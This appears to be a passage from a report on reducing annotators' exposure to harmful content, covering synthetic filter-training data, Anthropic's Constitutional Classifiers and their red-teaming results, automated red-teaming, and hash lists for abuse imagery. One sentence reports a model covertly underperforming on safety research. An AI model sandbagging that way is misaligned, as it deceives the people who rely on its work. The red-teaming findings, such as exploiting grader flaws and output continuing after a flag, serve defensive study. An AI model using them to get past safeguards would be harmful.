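Exposure per person also depends on staffing. If software removes 90% of harmful viewings and the company keeps a fifth of the team, each person sees half as much harmful content as before. If the company keeps a twentieth, each person sees twice as much. The studies of model-assisted labelling measured accuracy, cost and sometimes the share of harmful items, but not how graphic the remaining items were, how many each person viewed or how those people felt afterwards.

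Hard items take longer, so if an employer automates the easy ones and keeps the old quota, people have to work faster at a job that has also become worse. Mixing the random audit into the same queue would help a little, because people would see more harmless items between the harmful ones. For example, if 40% of 300 difficult items and 10% of 400 audit items are harmful, the combined queue is 23% harmful. People would still see the same total number of harmful items, but the team needs the audit anyway.

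A company could find out how automation affects its workers by recording how many items each person views, and how severe those items are, for a month before automating and several months after. Most moderation software already logs who reviewed each item. The company would need to add a severity rating, which a model could supply, and a short confidential questionnaire about sleep and intrusive memories.

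## Can synthetic examples replace real harmful content?

Synthetic examples can replace much of the real material that teams use to train filters, but teams still need real cases to test the filters. Synthetic data works best when a written rule can define the harm, as with instructions for making chemical weapons. It is less dependable for hate speech and self-harm, where teams usually need some real posts as well to train a filter. Images of child sexual abuse are a separate case because generating them is generally a crime.

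### How teams make synthetic safety data

A team starts by writing down what the filter should catch and what it should let through. Anthropic calls this list a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one for chemical weapons. It lists harmful topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, including school chemistry, cooking and household cleaners.

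A model then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones matter because a filter trained only on weapons questions and small talk may block anything that mentions a chemical. Adding examples based on the harmless list made Anthropic's classifiers more than 40% more robust. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and disguises them as attackers would. Another model removes any refusals.

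Models can generate and filter synthetic text without anyone having to read it. People still see harmful material beforehand, when they learn enough about a harm to describe it, and afterwards, when they check samples and test the filter.

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much synthetic examples can reduce the reading people have to do. Eight models wrote 791,283 statements about 34 groups, in the voices of 2,285 fictional characters. A model had inferred more than half of the characters from hateful posts on the message board 4chan. Six models then voted on whether each statement was hate speech.

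People checked three samples of 400 items, with three annotators per item, for a total of 3,600 judgments. Labeling all 67,452 texts in the final training set the same way would have taken about 202,000 judgments. But the text the annotators read was probably about as unpleasant as real harmful content, since they mistook 59% of the synthetic samples for human writing.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

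Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop its chatbot, Claude, from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the 2025 versions, one classifier checks what the user types and another checks Claude's reply as it appears. The best-known results come from different versions of the system, so they don't show that any single version did everything well.

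| | 2025 prototype | Later 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | All four kinds of weapon | Chemical weapons | All four kinds of weapon |
| Main test | About 4,720 hours of human red-teaming | Automated attacks | About 1,736 hours of human red-teaming |
| Result | Nobody got all ten forbidden answers | Blocked 95% of attacks, against 14% without classifiers | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |
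| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Computing cost | Classifiers as large as the chatbot | 23.7% on top of running the chatbot | 3.5% of what a rebuilt older system cost |

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a successful method. About 183 took an active part. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. The test was demanding, but the prototype also refused 44% of ordinary conversations, too many for a usable product.

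The later version fixed most of that. It added refusals in about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations, but chemists would notice them more than other people, because the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes. Human red-teamers didn't attack this version, so its 95% block rate applies only to the kinds of attack the researchers had thought to include.

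In the successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a detector that uses very little compute screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. This explains much of the fall in compute. The fall in refusals is smaller than it looks, because the older type of system refused 0.073% of traffic when the researchers rebuilt it, compared with 0.05% for the successor.

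About 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt system exposed 13 serious weaknesses. At that rate, 198,000 attempts on the new system would be expected to expose about 3.7, but red-teamers found one. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, red-teamers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably more robust, but the red-team results alone aren't enough to establish this.

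The training data also seems to have included real attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested their low-compute detector on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used for training, which implies that other red-teamers' work was.

This is the strongest case for synthetic safety data, but it concerns a harm that is relatively easy to read about. Instructions for purifying a chemical are dangerous because people can use them, though reading them would disturb few annotators. The same success with graphic abuse would spare people much more distress, but nobody has demonstrated it yet.

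### Synthetic against real training data

The fairest test is to train the same model on real, synthetic and mixed data, then try each version on real cases. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023) did this for ten tasks. In the humour recognition task, the RoBERTa model scored 95.3% when trained on real data, 84.0% on synthetic data and 94.6% on both. The models learned quickly from the synthetic examples, but the examples seemed to lack variety.

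For hate speech, *PersonaHate* comes close to this design. The table shows F1 scores for filters that are all versions of RoBERTa. The first column of scores is the average over three tests made of people's posts, and the second is the score on a test that language models wrote.

| Training data | Human-written tests | Machine-written test |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 70.4% | 87.1% |
| Real toxic comments | 69.1% | 78.1% |
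| Real toxic comments, then synthetic | 69.8% | 87.1% |
| Examples people wrote to fool a filter | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Examples people wrote to fool a filter, then synthetic | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Thirteen existing hate-speech datasets | 77.1% | 82.7% |
| Thirteen existing hate-speech datasets, then synthetic | 76.3% | 87.1% |

*PersonaHate* reports that synthetic data raised the average score across four tests for all three of the filters that had already been trained on other data. Nearly all of the gain came from the one machine-written test, and scores on posts by people barely changed. A company that wants to catch abuse from its users should therefore give little weight to results on machine-written tests.

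Synthetic data alone did about as well as real toxic comments but clearly worse than the 13 datasets. The comparison is imperfect because the filters had different amounts of training and some of the 13 datasets may overlap with the tests.

The benefit was much larger for models that had little relevant training beforehand. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, improved from 68.2% to 75.9% on the human-written tests. The researchers also generated 540 examples about newer targets of hate, such as people who wore masks during the pandemic. Training on these examples raised the strongest existing filter's F1 on such topics from 61.1% to 72.7%.

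Other studies fit this pattern. *ToxiGAN* (2026) found that carefully guided synthetic text could be as useful as real labelled data when real data was scarce. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025), synthetic posts helped filters recognise unfamiliar expressions without making them worse on familiar ones. But *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (Casula and Tonelli, 2025) found that results could differ greatly between target groups, and that simpler ways of varying existing text sometimes worked better than language models. A filter could therefore improve on average but get worse for disabled people, for example.

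There is less evidence on self-harm. The closest comparison is *SynSym* (2026), which trained a model to recognise psychiatric symptoms. The model learned general ways of describing symptoms from synthetic examples, but these weren't enough for it to match the labels people had given to social media posts, so the researchers trained it further on real posts from sites such as Reddit. Part of the mismatch arose because the datasets used different diagnostic frameworks, which more realistic synthetic examples wouldn't fix.

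### Why synthetic examples fall short

Synthetic abuse can be repetitive, and models trained on it can perform worse than models trained on human-written abuse. In *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) trained models to rewrite toxic sentences politely. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether its rewrites were polite, fluent and faithful to the original meaning. Training on human-written toxic sentences produced a score of 0.481. Training on synthetic versions of the same sentences produced scores of 0.428 to 0.459, and training on negative film reviews with synthetic insults added produced scores of 0.322 to 0.362.

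The researchers blame a narrow vocabulary. One generator's most frequent swear word appeared 15,413 times, while the most frequent one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. The human data contained 390 different insults, and the synthetic sets contained between 293 and 386.

Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. The synthetic set with 386 insults had almost as many as the human set, but the model trained on it scored only 0.338. The model's rewrites were polite enough but often changed the meaning, probably because the film reviews made poor training pairs. The human data also had an advantage because it came from the same collection as the test data.

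Generators also produce milder text than requested. *ToxiGAN* notes that GPT-4 and Llama 3 were reluctant or unable to produce explicitly toxic text, even with prompts designed to elicit it. In *PersonaHate*, half of the prompts asked for a character's negative views of a group, but fewer than one in five of those prompts can have produced a text that the judges called hateful. Many of the other responses were presumably refusals or mild complaints. A filter trained mainly on mild examples may miss extreme ones or classify ordinary criticism as hate.

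Slang and coded language are even harder, because a generator can't use a phrase that is in neither its training data nor its prompt. GPT-4o-mini, one of the *PersonaHate* generators and judges, had an F1 of 85.5% on anti-Asian hate but only 39.0% on mask-related hate. A model that fails to detect a coded insult is unlikely to write or label one correctly. Someone who follows the communities that use a new term has to notice it before a model can produce variations.

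Synthetic examples can also help test for dialect bias. *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (2024) describes a project that used GPT-3 to rephrase tweets with features of African American English, then used the results to test and correct a toxicity detector. This is an inexpensive way to find some biases, but GPT-3's version of a dialect may be a caricature, so speakers of the dialect should check it.

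Errors by the models that label the data carry over into the filter. In the *PersonaHate* check, the models' labels matched the majority human view on 87% of 400 texts. The models matched the human label on 276 (98%) of the 281 texts where all three annotators agreed. On the 119 texts that divided the annotators, they matched the majority only about 72 times (61%), which is not much better than chance. Four of the six labeling models had also generated text, so their labels may reflect the same blind spots as the text they were judging.

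Using more generators helps somewhat. With 10,000 training examples in each case, eight models gave an average F1 3.9 points higher than one.

### Automated red-teaming

Software can also attack a model, which saves people from having to invent the abuse themselves. The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how well it replaces them. Suppose a program finds 5,000 successful attacks that exploit the same three weaknesses, while a human team finds 60 that exploit twelve. Fixing everything the program found would leave at least nine weaknesses open.

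Anthropic's experience suggests that automated attacks cover known weaknesses better than unknown ones. Sharma and colleagues gave a model descriptions of existing attack techniques and had it write new attacks for training. This helped the prototype classifier, but they left such data out of the later version because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful ones and confused the classifier.

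Human red-teamers found different kinds of problems. One red-teamer's report led the company to discover that the system kept sending text for a short time after the classifier had flagged a reply. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited flaws in the automatic grading, with answers that earned points but would have been little use to an attacker. An automated test with the same grader might have counted those answers as successes without anyone noticing.

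The choice of questions also matters. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest, so an automated test built around a few difficult questions would make a system look safer than it is.

Combining people with software may work best. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no method that worked on every question against an intermediate version of the newer system. Experts outside the programme found such methods using automated tools and a lot of effort. To compare the approaches directly, researchers could give a human team, an automated tool and a mixed team the same budget and target system, then count the distinct weaknesses each found. They should also count the harmful replies people read, because a mixed team could find more weaknesses but expose its members to more abuse.

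### The human work behind synthetic data

Calling data synthetic can make it easy to overlook the people who help produce it. Zhang and colleagues, who studied content workers, describe this labour as unrecognised. They also note concerns about whether automated red-teaming finds enough kinds of harm and whether it reduces people's exposure to harmful content.

People wrote the 4chan posts behind the characters in *PersonaHate*, although the paper presents its filters as working "without relying on human-authored hate speech training data". Annotators labelled the 14,385 posts that the researchers used to choose their voting rule, and the posts in three of the four tests. For *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, people validated roughly 8,000 posts, about 1,000 for each of eight tests.

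Anthropic's red-teamers sent about 1.7 million queries to the four systems in the 2026 paper. On the final system, they averaged one query every 32 seconds. At that speed they probably didn't read every reply in full, so the number of queries is a poor measure of what they saw. The companies could instead report how many harmful items people wrote or read at each stage.

Synthetic examples still help, because asking people to make a few thousand judgments is much better than asking them to make 200,000. But if a paper barely mentions those judgments, a manager may conclude that the dataset involved no people and so not budget for reviewers' breaks or counselling.

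### Can teams rely on models to do this?

Many models refuse to write abuse. In *PersonaHate*, Claude-3-Haiku gave usable text for 12.3% of prompts, Gemini-2.5-Flash for 20.1% and Llama-3.1-8B for 99.2%. Newer models may behave differently. Anthropic avoided the problem by using an internal model without the usual safety training. Most outside researchers can't get access to such a model.

Open refusals are easy to count. Some models instead add disclaimers or discuss hatred in general terms, and a second filter in *PersonaHate* caught such responses in a further 8.6% of outputs. Hidden failures are worse. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research.

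A team can check the severity and variety of synthetic text by generating some in categories where it already has good examples and comparing the two. It should also use at least two models from different companies. If one model's text is much milder or more repetitive than the other's, someone should read a sample of that text before the team trains on it.

### Child sexual abuse material

A developer can't spare people from viewing child sexual abuse images by generating new ones. In the UK, the offence of making indecent images of children covers computer-generated images that look like photographs, and US federal law covers those that are indistinguishable from real ones. Building a safety filter is not a general defence in either country. Synthetic images can also harm real children, for instance by showing a real child's face.

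Companies rely on hash lists instead. In the UK, trained analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and removes this material, can lawfully assess suspected images. They add the hashes of confirmed images to a list, which companies can use without holding the images. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children does similar work in the United States. An ordinary hash changes if someone alters the file at all, so companies also use perceptual hashes, which can still match an image after resizing or compression.

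Hash lists concentrate exposure on a few analysts. New images aren't on any list, so finding them requires a trained detector. A developer can reduce its own role by giving its detector to a body legally allowed to hold the material. That body can run the detector on its own computers and return only the scores.

Chatbots are an easier case, because a team can teach one to refuse by training it on short written requests paired with refusals, without any examples of abusive replies.

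Testing whether an image generator can produce abuse images raises the same legal problem, because a successful test creates an illegal image. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the IWF, to carry out these tests. The proposal covers testing by approved organisations and does not give other developers a right to generate training data. A company would need its own authorisation, under rules already in force, before testing a model or generating such data.

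### Choosing between real, synthetic and mixed data

The choice between real and synthetic examples depends mainly on whether a written rule can define the harm and how quickly the language used in it changes. Except for the last row, these suggestions apply to text, because all the comparisons of real and synthetic data used text. Those comparisons offer little guidance on violent images or video.

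| Type of harm | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and other dangerous instructions | Mostly synthetic, with many harmless near-misses | Human red-teaming and a sample of ordinary traffic |
| Common insults and open hate speech | Existing real datasets, with synthetic examples for neglected groups | Recent real posts, with scores for each group |
| New slang, coded language and dialect | A few real examples first, then synthetic variations | Recent real posts, labelled by people who know the language |
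| Self-harm | Synthetic first, then real posts | Real posts, with clinicians checking difficult ones |
| Child sexual abuse images | No generated images; hash lists and detectors from authorised bodies | Tests by authorised bodies only |

For hate speech, a team should look for existing datasets before it generates or collects anything, because people have already viewed and labelled the posts in them. If it needs more data, it can label a real test set, train on synthetic data and then add real training posts in small batches. It should stop when another batch no longer improves the test score.

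Suppose a team planned to label 10,000 real posts for training and 1,000 for testing, with three annotators per post and half of the posts harmful. Annotators would view harmful posts 16,500 times. If the filter stopped improving after 1,000 real training posts and the team stopped labeling more, that number would fall to 3,000. Having one person check 500 synthetic examples, half of them harmful, would add about 250 views, leaving the total about 80% lower than planned.

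The team shouldn't shrink the test set to reduce viewing further. If a filter catches 90% of 500 harmful posts, the margin of error on that rate is about 2.6 percentage points either way. With 50 posts, the margin would be more than 8 points, and the team could easily mistake a worse filter for a better one.
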